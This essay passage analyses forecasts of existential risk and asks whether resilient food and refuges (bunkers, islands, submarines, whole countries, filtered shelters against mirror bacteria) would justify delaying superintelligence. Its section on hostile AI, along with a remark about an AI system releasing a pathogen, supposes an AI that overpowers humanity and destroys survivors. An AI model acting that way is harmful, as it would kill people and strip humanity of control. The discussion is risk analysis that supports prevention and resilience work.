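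All of these estimates are judgements, and small probabilities are hard to judge. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave a probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Commenting on the institute's announcement, one of its staff thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested them for it. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and half of those who signed up dropped out. Ord asks readers not to take his own numbers as completely objective, because they are meant to show the right order of magnitude (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

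Four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the results in a peer-reviewed journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, but the forecasts date from 2022. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) cites the war in Ukraine and a possible new arms race as reasons to think nuclear risk has risen. He sees changes in both directions on pandemic risk, because Covid-19 exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

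### Nuclear war

Nuclear war has almost no usable base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that most forecasters started from a base rate of zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that the choice of base rate could change an estimate tenfold or more. Near misses don't resolve the disagreement, because forecasters have to guess how close each one came to nuclear war.

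The superforecasters ended up putting the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and the experts put it at 8%. They were further apart on extinction, at 0.074% and 0.55%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure implies that a nuclear catastrophe would cause human extinction roughly 2% of the time according to the superforecasters and 7% according to the experts. (This is crude, since the median forecaster on one question need not be the median forecaster on the other.) So the groups disagree mainly about what would happen after a nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that this disagreement stems from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun and harvests fail. Some forecasters expected one even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would produce one. The sceptics added that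 a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as isolated Pacific islands.

Even a small chance of extinction per war matters if wars are likely enough. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would still have been over four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual risk from all natural causes.

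### Pandemics, natural and engineered

Forecasters had better data on natural pandemics than on any other hazard they considered. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams estimated a historical rate of 0.1% to 0.5% a year for pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Several teams noted that this rate implies a 20 to 24% chance of such a pandemic by 2100. The forecasts were much lower, at about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for biorisk experts, mostly because forecasters expected modern medicine and vaccines to keep working.

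Losing a tenth of humanity is a much higher threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's population but took decades. Extinction is harder still, because a pathogen would have to reach nearly everyone in every environment. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes this as humanity's great advantage. Both groups accordingly thought that at most about one in a hundred natural pandemic catastrophes would end in extinction.

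Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about engineered pandemics. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%. Biorisk experts put them at 3% and 1%, so they thought a third of such catastrophes would kill almost everyone. Other published estimates, for slightly different outcomes, range from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%. No bioweapon is known or suspected to have killed 100,000 people, so there is no base rate to check these estimates against. The forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both lethal and contagious enough, and about why anyone would use a weapon that can't be aimed.

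The experts' figure gives the case for refuges its strongest support, but it has serious problems. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers also kept this question out of the team debates because they feared the discussion would produce dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer. The same experts gave a median forecast of zero bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of other routes to extinction, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If so, part of the figure is AI risk rather than background risk.

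### Lasting tyranny

A tyranny like Ord's "world in chains" is permanent by definition, so the only open question is how likely it is. The tournament's extinction question does not cover it, because a totalitarian world could have eight billion people, far above the threshold of 5,000. Ord gives no separate figure for it either. Other catastrophes could help bring such a regime about. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) describes how an authoritarian government might take root while the world was weak after a disaster, and how advanced technology might then make its power permanent. Resilience could shorten that period of weakness by speeding recovery, but it could do little else to prevent such a regime and could not undo one.

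### How often would a collapse be permanent?

The published evidence on how often survivors would fail to rebuild is thin. Dividing Ord's figure for nuclear war by the tournament's estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe implies that only 1 to 2% of such catastrophes would be permanent. GiveWell gives no number and says only that full recovery is "significantly more likely than not", because historians disagree about why the rapid progress of recent centuries happened. These estimates put the chance that survivors would fail to rebuild between about 1% and somewhere below 50%.

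The range matters because catastrophes are much more likely than extinctions. GiveWell argues that, AI aside, disasters killing hundreds of millions of people therefore put about as much of the long-term future at risk as extinction does. By the tournament superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war would pose as much permanent risk through failed recovery as through extinction if survivors failed to recover only 2% of the time. By the nuclear experts' estimates, they would have to fail 7% of the time. The argument is weaker for engineered pandemics if the biorisk experts are right, because survivors would have to fail to recover half the time.

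David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and his colleagues in resilient food research hold that famine and the collapse that might follow it endanger far more of the long-term future than Ord's figure for nuclear war suggests. For nuclear war to match Ord's 330 in a million for engineered pandemics, the chance of non-recovery would have to be about a third at the experts' rate of nuclear catastrophe, or about two-thirds at the superforecasters' rate. A third is conceivable, but two-thirds is outside the range that GiveWell's judgement allows.

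### Passing the same dangers twice

A recovered world has to pass the same dangers again, and it may collapse more than once.

Take some invented figures. A civilisation at the present level of technology has a 70% chance of getting through to lasting safety, a 10% chance of permanent ruin and a 20% chance of collapse. After a collapse, survivors rebuild nine times in ten and face the same odds once more. The chance V of eventual safety then satisfies

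V = 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V

which gives 85%. Just after a collapse the chance is nine-tenths of that, or 77%. When every attempt is equally hard, a collapse costs only the risk that nobody rebuilds.

Now suppose that rebuilt civilisations have worse odds, with a 50% chance of getting through, a 30% chance of ruin and a 20% chance of another collapse. Today's chance of eventual safety is then 81%, but after a collapse it is only 55%. A collapse therefore removes about a third of humanity's prospects, even though survivors still rebuild nine times in ten. On the experts' figures, a loss of that size would make the risk from nuclear war rival Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The resilient-food researchers' view can therefore hold even if survivors are very likely to rebuild, but it depends on rebuilt civilisations having worse odds than ours, and there are no data on that.

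### The share that each measure could reach

In the timing model, s is the share of the permanent hazard that a resilience measure can address. Resilient food addresses nuclear, volcanic and impact winters, which block sunlight. Refuges might also help against engineered pandemics. The table gives the maximum s for each measure under different estimates. It counts all nuclear risk as if it came from winter and famine, which overstates the maximum for resilient food. The experts' rows cover only nuclear weapons and pathogens.

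| Estimate | Permanent hazard per year | Sunlight-blocking catastrophes | Engineered pandemics | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.09% | 1% | 37% | 62% |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 0.001% | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, if one in ten surviving societies never recovers | 0.009% | 71% | 13% | 15% |
| Experts, extinction only | 0.02% | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| Experts, if one in ten surviving societies never recovers | 0.03% | 50% | 46% | 4% |

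On Ord's figures, sunlight-blocking catastrophes are a very small part of the background risk and engineered pandemics are a large part. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, a food programme that worked perfectly would lengthen the best wait by about six weeks, and refuges that made every engineered pandemic recoverable would lengthen it by about four and a half years. Together they would remove less than half of the background risk, because most of it comes from unfamiliar or unforeseen dangers, and nobody can say how much a bunker or a seed store would help against those. General preparations, such as stores of knowledge, might help against some of them.

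The superforecasters' figures reverse the proportions, since resilient food could address most of the permanent hazard they see. But that hazard is so small that it gives hardly any reason to hurry. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, their extinction figures already imply a best wait of almost 70 years. Resilience investment would lengthen that wait while reducing the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

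Resilient food helps the argument most when some failed recoveries are added to the experts' figures. The hazard is then about 0.03% a year, and resilient food could address up to half of it, which would lengthen the best wait by about seven years. That estimate depends on the chance of non-recovery, the number with the least evidence behind it.

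## Which catastrophes could people in a refuge survive?

On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for about 37% of the permanent hazard. Refuges could remove all of that share only if they enabled humanity to recover from every such pandemic. How much they could remove depends on how many survivors it would take to restart humanity, whether the people inside would outlive the catastrophe, and whether people outside would recover without their help.

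### How few survivors would be enough?

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) starts from the sizes of past disasters. For wars, plagues and earthquakes, the chance that an event kills more than s people falls roughly in proportion to s<sup>−α</sup>. For wars, α is about 0.41, so doubling the death toll lowers the chance of reaching it by only about a quarter. If that pattern held for wars larger than any so far, the very largest wars would account for most of the expected deaths from war.

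Nobody has data on wars that kill nearly everyone, so Hanson compared two guesses about how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they differ little, a disaster leaves either a large population or nobody, and the war curve implies a chance of about one in a thousand each year that everyone dies. Hanson saw no point in preparing for survivors then, because almost no disaster would leave humanity near the borderline between survival and extinction. If people differ a lot, many huge disasters stop short of killing everyone. The yearly chance of extinction then falls below one in three million, and the chance that fewer than 100 people remain is one in 500,000.

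Hanson assumed that 100 survivors living close together could save the species. On his second guess, refuges that always kept 100 people alive would remove a hazard of about two in a million per year, which would lengthen Binder's best wait of 23 years by about a week. On his first guess, the hazard is as large as Binder's whole background hazard, but Hanson does not expect refuges to help in that case because people differ too little in how hard they are to kill. That reasoning concerns the differences between people today. A deep and isolated enough shelter would create a larger difference by making its occupants far harder to kill than everyone else.

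Hanson chose 100 people as a reference point for his analysis. He supports the figure with genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Jason Matheny used the same evidence in a 2007 paper, which the philosopher Beckstead (2015) quotes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*. Matheny wrote that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but that this would be a small setback compared with extinction. He knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge built for this purpose.

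Founder groups are weak evidence about a shelter's chances, because only the groups that succeeded left descendants for geneticists to study. Pitcairn Island has had a small population for 200 years, but an earlier one died out. The first Americans also knew how to live off wild land, which few people in a modern bunker could do. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* puts the minimum viable population at between 100 and 1,000. Hanson thinks many thousands might be needed if the survivors were scattered across the Earth and couldn't reach one another.

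Hanson would reduce the number of people needed by storing sperm or other genetic material, perhaps until a single fertile woman was enough. He calculates that cutting the number from 1,000 to ten would help as much as making such disasters fifty times rarer, but with an α of 0.41 it would be equivalent to making them only six or seven times rarer. He would also fill refuges with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people can't run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He thinks today's machines would soon break down and most books would be of no practical use to the survivors.

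He expects humanity to regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk of extinction over that period would be only about 2%. But a few hundred people in one valley would be much easier to wipe out than an established species, so most of the danger would come early.

### A shelter that is never empty

In *Existential Risks*, a paper on unforeseen extinction events, Jebari (2014) borrows a principle from safety engineering. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in unexpected ways, so they add independent barriers, each of which should be enough to stop or limit the damage. A lifeboat, for example, is useful whatever caused the ship to sink. Jebari proposes an underground shelter as a similar safeguard for humanity. It would always have people in it, because a pathogen with a long incubation period could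 otherwise enter with the first people to take cover.

About 150 people would live there, a group small enough for each person to keep up stable relationships with all the others. Most would be aged 18 to 40. The state would draft them at random, as the United States drafts jurors, quarantine them for at least a few weeks and replace them every year or so. The shelter would need provisions for decades, indoor farms, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor, such as a Toshiba design that runs for 30 years without refuelling. Frozen embryos would add genetic variety. Unlike Hanson, Jebari would equip the survivors to restore industry quickly, because people have already dug up most of the easily reached coal and oil.

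Jebari also worries that infected or desperate people might try to get into the shelter, and that residents with family outside might try to get out. He suggests a secret location and a temporary lock that closes automatically on a sign of global catastrophe, such as a sudden collapse in share prices. But the annual draft would make the location hard to keep secret, because after ten years some 1,500 randomly chosen citizens would know roughly where the shelter was and what it contained.

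Jebari estimates the shelter's cost by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would be far cheaper than a Moon colony for 80 people, which he estimates would cost about $700 billion plus $150 billion a year. The submarine comparison is rough, since no navy has to feed a crew for decades without resupply.

### Beckstead's test

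Beckstead treats a refuge as a bet on three conditions:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that allow them to help civilisation recover when people outside could not, at least not without them.

He argues that if any condition fails, there is no distinctive case for building the refuge. He sets aside how likely the catastrophes are and checks whether the other two conditions hold for the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed. He considers only one catastrophe at a time and omits lasting tyranny because refuges would do little about it.

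| Catastrophe | Would people in the refuge survive? | Could they do something for recovery that others could not? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI, alien invasion | Probably not, because a powerful enemy could destroy any survivors | No |
| Self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, physics disasters, the shutdown of a simulation we live in | Probably not, because the destruction would be too complete | No |
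| Earthquakes, hurricanes | Yes | No, because most of humanity would survive as well |
| Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Perhaps for a while | Hardly, because the environment would stay damaged for too long |
| Pathogen designed to kill everyone | Yes, if the refuge had closed in time | Possibly, as the only survivors or the only ones able to rebuild |
| Cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactivity | Yes, with food for decades | Possibly, but the weapon is unlikely to work |
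| Nuclear, volcanic or impact winter | Yes, with enough food | Possibly, through isolation |
| Social collapse after a pandemic or war | Yes | Possibly, through coordination |

Beckstead doubts that a refuge would ever hold the only survivors of a sudden disaster. For nuclear war, he cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out exchange would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days, leaving many millions alive. A cobalt bomb could in theory contaminate land for decades. But according to the public record nobody has built one, and a 1950 analysis cast doubt on whether the fallout would spread evenly enough to reach everyone.

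To cause human extinction, a pandemic would have to reach people who avoid all contact with outsiders. Survival International, a charity for tribal peoples, counts more than 100 largely uncontacted groups. To infect them, an attacker might have to spray pathogens from aircraft or design a disease that animals carry. Beckstead finds it more plausible that such groups would survive but never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The historian Joel Mokyr argues that industry arose only because of an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If he is right, people in a refuge who know that culture might restore industry where isolated peoples would not, though their success would not be guaranteed.

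After an eruption or nuclear war, a refuge could add almost nothing to the world's remaining food, so its advantage would be isolation. If the remaining grain could keep some people alive but not everyone, fighting or a decision to share equally might use it up before the harvests returned. People in a secret and well-stocked refuge would escape both. Beckstead thinks it conceivable but perhaps unlikely that a refuge would make the difference, because an armed group that seized a few grain silos, or a remote community of survivalists, might do just as well.

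Social collapse would leave even more survivors outside the refuge. Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive, which today would mean over 800,000 people. Jebari's 150 residents would add about one person for every 5,000 survivors, many of whom would already know how to farm or hunt. But the residents would have a working organisation, with food, tools and useful skills in one place, which scattered survivors of a terrible pandemic might struggle to assemble. Turchin and Green report that Jebari made a similar point at a 2017 workshop, saying that refuges could pass on culture and serve as rallying points even if many people survived elsewhere.

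### The shelters that already exist

Beckstead's doubt comes partly from the refuges that humanity already has, though it didn't plan them as such. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, which have room for its 7.6 million people and a million more, and hold food for four and a half months. At least nine countries have bunkers that would keep a government running. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each with a crew of typically over 100 who can stay under water for more than 90 days. Private companies also sell places in shelters. One of them, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and claims that some can protect people for up to five years.

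These figures are more than ten years old. Most of these places would fail as refuges for the species. Missiles might arrive before officials reach their bunkers. Mount Weather, one of the main American bunkers, began as an all-male facility, and Beckstead questions whether submarine crews have the right mix of men and women to repopulate the Earth. Few shelters hold more than about a year's food. The biggest problem is that hardly anyone lives in the bunkers in normal times, so a pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms could get in with the occupants. Submarines and uncontacted peoples are the exceptions, because they are already isolated when a catastrophe starts.

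Beckstead concludes that it is very doubtful that people in a refuge would be the only survivors of a catastrophe, and somewhat doubtful that they would play a crucial role in recovery. He conjectures that ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, spreading the skills and supplies that survivors need, and testing emergency food production would help more. His argument is weakest on dangers that nobody has foreseen. He assumes that they will resemble the known ones, in which a refuge is usually either useless or unnecessary, but they may not. By Ord's figures, unforeseen dangers and other less familiar human-made ones make up more than half of the background risk.

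Beckstead's two reasons a refuge might not help also have opposite implications for the timing of superintelligence. If everyone inside would die, the refuge leaves the background hazard unchanged. If enough people would survive outside, the catastrophe was recoverable without a refuge and gives little reason to hurry AI. Refuges matter most to people who share the biorisk experts' fear that an engineered pathogen could cause extinction. If refuges made half of the engineered pandemics in Ord's estimate recoverable, the optimal delay before building superintelligence would grow by about two years, assuming AI risk falls by 10% a year.

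### Little protection against a hostile AI

Beckstead thinks a runaway AI would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Bunkers, submarines and islands depend on being hard to find or not worth attacking, and neither is likely to protect people for long from a system that could defeat the rest of humanity.

Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide that small groups in remote places are not worth the effort of hunting down while they pose no immediate threat, although this could change over time. They also consider a large army of drones that attacks people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. People on an island without robots might survive until the drones ran out of fuel and ammunition. It is reasonable to hope to outlast a malfunctioning weapon this way, but not a system that can plan and make more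 of what it needs. Even if such a system left a few islanders alone, humanity would have lost control of almost everything else, so the catastrophe would still be absorbing.

This limit partly helps the resilience reply, because refuges favour waiting if they protect people much better from other dangers than from AI. If refuges could turn half of all AI catastrophes into recoverable ones, that would in effect halve today's AI risk, and by Binder's formula the best date for building superintelligence would be about seven years earlier.

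### Cutting a refuge off from the surface

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, see more promise in refuges if they are well designed. They want a refuge to be isolated, secret, self-sufficient and permanently occupied, and to start with enough people. They also want people to be able to reach it, like living there and be able to watch the outside world from it. Some of these aims conflict, since a place that is easy to reach is harder to keep secret.

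Baum and colleagues' ideal is surface-independence, which means complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. It protects people from the catastrophe and from hostile survivors afterwards, but makes everyday life very difficult. Stored food takes up space. Plants freshen the air but need light, and using sunlight would make the refuge dependent on the surface, while lamps take a great deal of power. Baum and colleagues therefore consider making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy but may produce less pleasant meals.

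The electricity used in an underground refuge ends up as heat, which would overheat the refuge if it weren't removed. A person eats about 120 watts' worth of food energy. If, for illustration, lamps and crops turned 1% of the electricity into food, each resident would need about 12 kilowatts for food alone, and a shelter for 150 people would produce nearly two megawatts of heat. Baum and colleagues suggest removing the heat through networks of pipes in the surrounding rock, or building refuges near flowing groundwater or inside ice.

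Refuges in space would be even more isolated. *Delaying The Inevitable* (2008), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, quotes an article in which Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković call settling space sooner perhaps the most effective way to reduce the risk of human extinction. To offset the expense, Baum and colleagues would add refuges to missions that governments and companies already want to fly for science, politics or profit. Jebari doubts that any off-world colony will be feasible in the next few decades, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in the Moon's weak gravity. Turchin and Green think adequate shelters on Earth could protect people from most catastrophes they could survive on the Moon or Mars, except very large impacts, several long-lasting pandemics at once, and massive, irreversible warming.

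Better engineering helps with Beckstead's second condition, that the people inside survive, but does much less for the third, because even a perfectly sealed shelter is unnecessary if enough people outside survive the catastrophe. Turchin and Green address this gap by arguing that disasters quickly become rarer as they get larger. A disaster that kills everyone outside is therefore more likely to be just severe enough to do so than far worse, and a refuge could survive it. This is reasonable for eruptions and asteroids, but not for a hostile AI or a weapon designed to reach everyone, because chance does not set their severity. And if disasters become rarer as fast as the argument requires, those that kill everyone outside are also very rare.

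### Islands and submarines

An island may isolate people more cheaply than a bunker, since the sea already surrounds it and some people already live there. Turchin and Green look for islands several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with a population of 100 to 1,000, fertile land, an energy source, a harbour and hills high enough to escape a tsunami. Preferably, the island would have no airport, because aircraft spread disease. They think only a few of Earth's roughly one million islands qualify, and they compare 15.

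Their favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean about 3,000 km from Réunion. A return voyage takes 28 days. The main island has fresh water, edible plants and about 3,000 sheep, and the winds around Antarctica might delay the arrival of soot or radioactive dust from the north. But only about 45 people live there, at a scientific station, fewer than even the lowest estimate of a viable population. The island also has no large trees for building ships, so without careful preparation survivors might never leave.

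Islands have other weaknesses. Migratory birds can carry influenza past any quarantine, and a large impact or a landslide can send a giant wave across an ocean. Turchin and Green therefore suggest combining refuges. A nuclear submarine could protect its crew through months of intense radiation or disease and then dock at a prepared island, while a bunker on the island could protect people from the immediate effects of a disaster. Such a combination would cost more, but it would protect against both short, violent catastrophes and long, slow ones.

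### Whole countries as refuges

Unlike a shelter, New Zealand already has universities, hospitals, farms, factories and a working government, which matters for Beckstead's third condition. It had about 4.7 million people when Turchin and Green compared the islands. They think it might keep mid-twentieth-century technology without outside help, and that its people could resettle the Earth in several centuries, compared with up to 20,000 years for Hanson's 100 survivors.

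Turchin and Green also argue that survivors elsewhere might not rebuild while looting useful goods from the ruins is easier than making new ones. Those survivors may lose productive skills and become better at violence. A large island that looters can't reach could keep its schools open and eventually grow stronger than the gangs on the continents. It might also handle the next dangerous technology better than a society that had to start again, which would reduce the share of humanity's prospects lost even in a recoverable catastrophe.

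In a 2020 paper on extreme pandemics, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tried to rank such countries. They scored 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, with the others well behind.

Boyd and Wilson later studied which island nations could still feed themselves if a catastrophe blocked sunlight, and compared those nations on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. Boyd and Wilson's closer study of New Zealand is less encouraging than Turchin and Green's account. Without trade, the country would struggle to supply energy and could not make some essential parts, and the failure of one system could cause others to fail even if nobody went hungry.

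COVID-19 gave some evidence on whether a whole society can shut out a pathogen. TerraDaily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe* (2022) describes a paper by Baum and Vanessa Adams concluding that China and Western Australia were successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. Neither is a remote island, and China has land borders with 14 countries, so a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated. Turchin and Green report that strict quarantine prevented any deaths from the 1918 influenza in New Caledonia and American Samoa.

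Western Australia opened its border in March 2022, after nearly all its adults had been vaccinated against COVID-19. China dropped its controls in December 2022, and the virus infected most of the population within weeks. Quarantine gives a country time, but that time is worth much less if nobody develops a vaccine or treatment, for example because the outside world has collapsed.

Both places also had some warning. Western Australia could close its border because doctors elsewhere had already identified the disease, and most infected people fell ill or tested positive within two weeks. An attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads undetected for much longer and release it in many cities at once. The pathogen might then already be inside the country by the time a government noticed. A shelter that is always occupied would not need this warning.

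## Can shelters protect people from engineered pathogens?

Pandemics are the hardest threat for a refuge to protect against, because a pathogen can come in with the occupants and may still be outside when they leave. The difficulty depends on how the disease spreads. The biologist Kevin Esvelt distinguishes "wildfire" pandemics, which spread fast and visibly, from "stealth" pandemics, in which carriers infect others long before falling ill. Since late 2024, scientists have also warned of organisms that might live in soil, water and plants without needing people to carry them.

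### When would isolation have to begin?

In a wildfire pandemic, people can wait until the disease is detected before they protect themselves. Suppose 100 people catch it on the first day and cases double every three days. If doctors recognise the disease at 10,000 cases, they do so after about 20 days, and it takes nearly six more weeks to infect 1% of humanity. That gives a remote place time to close its border, as Western Australia did. People on an infected continent have less time, but they can use respirators and keep their distance while researchers work on a vaccine.

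A stealth pandemic gives no such alarm. Suppose infections double every month and symptoms take two years to appear. In that time, 100 infections become 1.7 billion, so the disease is almost everywhere before anyone feels ill. People then have to isolate before the release, unless someone finds the pathogen in people who still seem healthy. The table shows how much early detection helps. It compares one refuge shared by 150 randomly chosen people, as many as would live in Jebari's shelter, with 25 separate shelters of six.

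| Share of the population silently infected | Chance that nobody in a refuge of 150 is infected | People out of 150 in infection-free shelters of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 149 |
| 1% | 22% | 141 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 110 |

Many small shelters work much better than one large refuge when warning comes late, because a single carrier endangers five other people instead of everyone in the refuge. This requires the shelters' occupants to stay apart until symptoms have had time to appear.

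An organism that lived in the environment would probably spread through soil and water more slowly than a respiratory disease spreads through airports, so people might be able to take shelter after its release. But they would have no obvious date for coming out.

### Mirror bacteria

The organism scientists have in mind is a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses almost only one form of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), no such organism exists and none could evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule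 at once.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might evade them all, and could then infect people, animals and plants and multiply outdoors without its usual predators. James Smith, who has worked to warn about the risk, told 80,000 Hours that the result could resemble life without an immune system, or a world where "you could catch Ebola from trees", though he added that this left out a lot of nuance.

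On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group, which included two Nobel laureates, published a 299-page technical report with its warning, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. Several members had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build a mirror organism within 10 to 30 years.

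Nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves, so the warning rests on inference from ordinary bacteria. One reason for doubt is that fewer nutrients in nature would suit such an organism, putting it at a disadvantage at first. British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. A commenter on the shelter proposal described below argued that some common antibiotics have no handedness and should still work, and that mirror versions of other antibiotics could work too. WHO agrees that a few existing drugs might work, but expects shortages and possible resistance, and thinks nobody could treat all the wild species at risk.

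Specialists are unsure how dangerous mirror life would be. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll at a meeting of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% said they didn't know, 34% called it very or extremely risky, and 27% called it moderately risky.

### Preventing the organism

Most official bodies have concentrated on prevention. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on an expert meeting held that January, separates single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines, from anything that can reproduce. A ban on both could stop useful research on drugs and materials. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, according to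 ECOticias. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders as a first step towards regulation. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urged governments to agree on red lines well before the technology is ready.

The United States went further on 28 July 2026, when it stopped federal funding for seven categories of dangerous research on pathogens. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the forbidden list. (GOF, or "gain of function", research gives a pathogen new abilities.) The policy covers only government-funded work, and new rules for privately funded work would need an act of Congress. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror life research by law, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article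 on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) stress prevention because the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, and there would be few reliable signs that it was near. They want the United States to cooperate openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. They would treat countermeasures and resilience only as "constrained contingencies". These priorities are sensible and count somewhat against shelters, since a government that built thousands of them could make its rivals wonder what it was planning.

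### A plastic room with very clean air

Soon after the scientists' warning, an entrepreneur who had worked on refuges for over two years published a design for a shelter against mirror bacteria. It is an inflatable plastic room that stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse. A fan draws outside air through several high-grade filters in a row and keeps the room's pressure above that outside, so air leaks out rather than in through any small hole. The room needs a building around it because a strong gust could overcome the pressure and push unfiltered air inside.

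The designer wanted the filters to reduce the number of bacteria in the air by 14 powers of ten, which means that one in 100 trillion gets through. He got this figure in four steps:

1. Four people, with a generous allowance of 40 cubic metres of air a day each, need about 58,000 cubic metres a year, which he rounded up to 100,000.
2. The air in the worst dust storms contains about 10 million living bacteria per cubic metre, so 10<sup>12</sup> bacteria would reach the filters in a year.
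3. He assumed that one inhaled bacterium could multiply and kill everyone inside.
4. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1% a year, the filters may pass only one in 10<sup>14</sup>.

A good filter of the type hospitals use lets through about one particle in 2,000, so in theory five in a row are enough. The best evidence comes from Cold War plants that had to remove plutonium dust from their exhaust air. Tests at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found that filters in series reduced particles by 12 powers of ten on average and 10 at worst, short of the 14 needed. At the designer's dust-storm concentration, about one bacterium a year would get into a shelter at the average performance and about 100 at the worst. The designer expects extra filters to close the gap. The dust-storm concentration is also very pessimistic as an average for a whole year. If the average were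 a thousandth as high, even the worst Los Alamos result would let only one bacterium into each shelter every ten years.

Nobody has tested the rest of the system to the same standard. The designer found no experiment that measured how well positive pressure keeps particles out at this level, so he relied on calculations and a cleanroom engineer's opinion. For the airlock, he would copy the tunnels that laboratories use to move germ-free mice between cages, which are sterilised with hydrogen peroxide vapour. People who went outside would need suits, and the best he found reduce exposure about 50,000-fold. At the dust-storm concentration, someone in such a suit would still breathe in over 150 bacteria an hour. Going outside would be reasonable only if the air were far cleaner or the sterile tunnels reached a vehicle.

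The designer's headline cost is less than $10,000 per person. His list of materials comes to $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Inflatable room | $10,300 |
| Water sterilisation | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Solar power, batteries and generator | $12,000 |
| Food for one year | $7,200 |
| One protective suit | $2,000 |
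| Hydrogen peroxide equipment | $5,000 |

This leaves out labour, design, furniture and a well, and provides only one suit for six people. He planned to sell the structure itself for $39,000. Adding the other items brings the cost to about $10,900 per place, which is still cheap. The materials for 17 such shelters, enough to house Hanson's 100 survivors for a year, would cost about $800,000.

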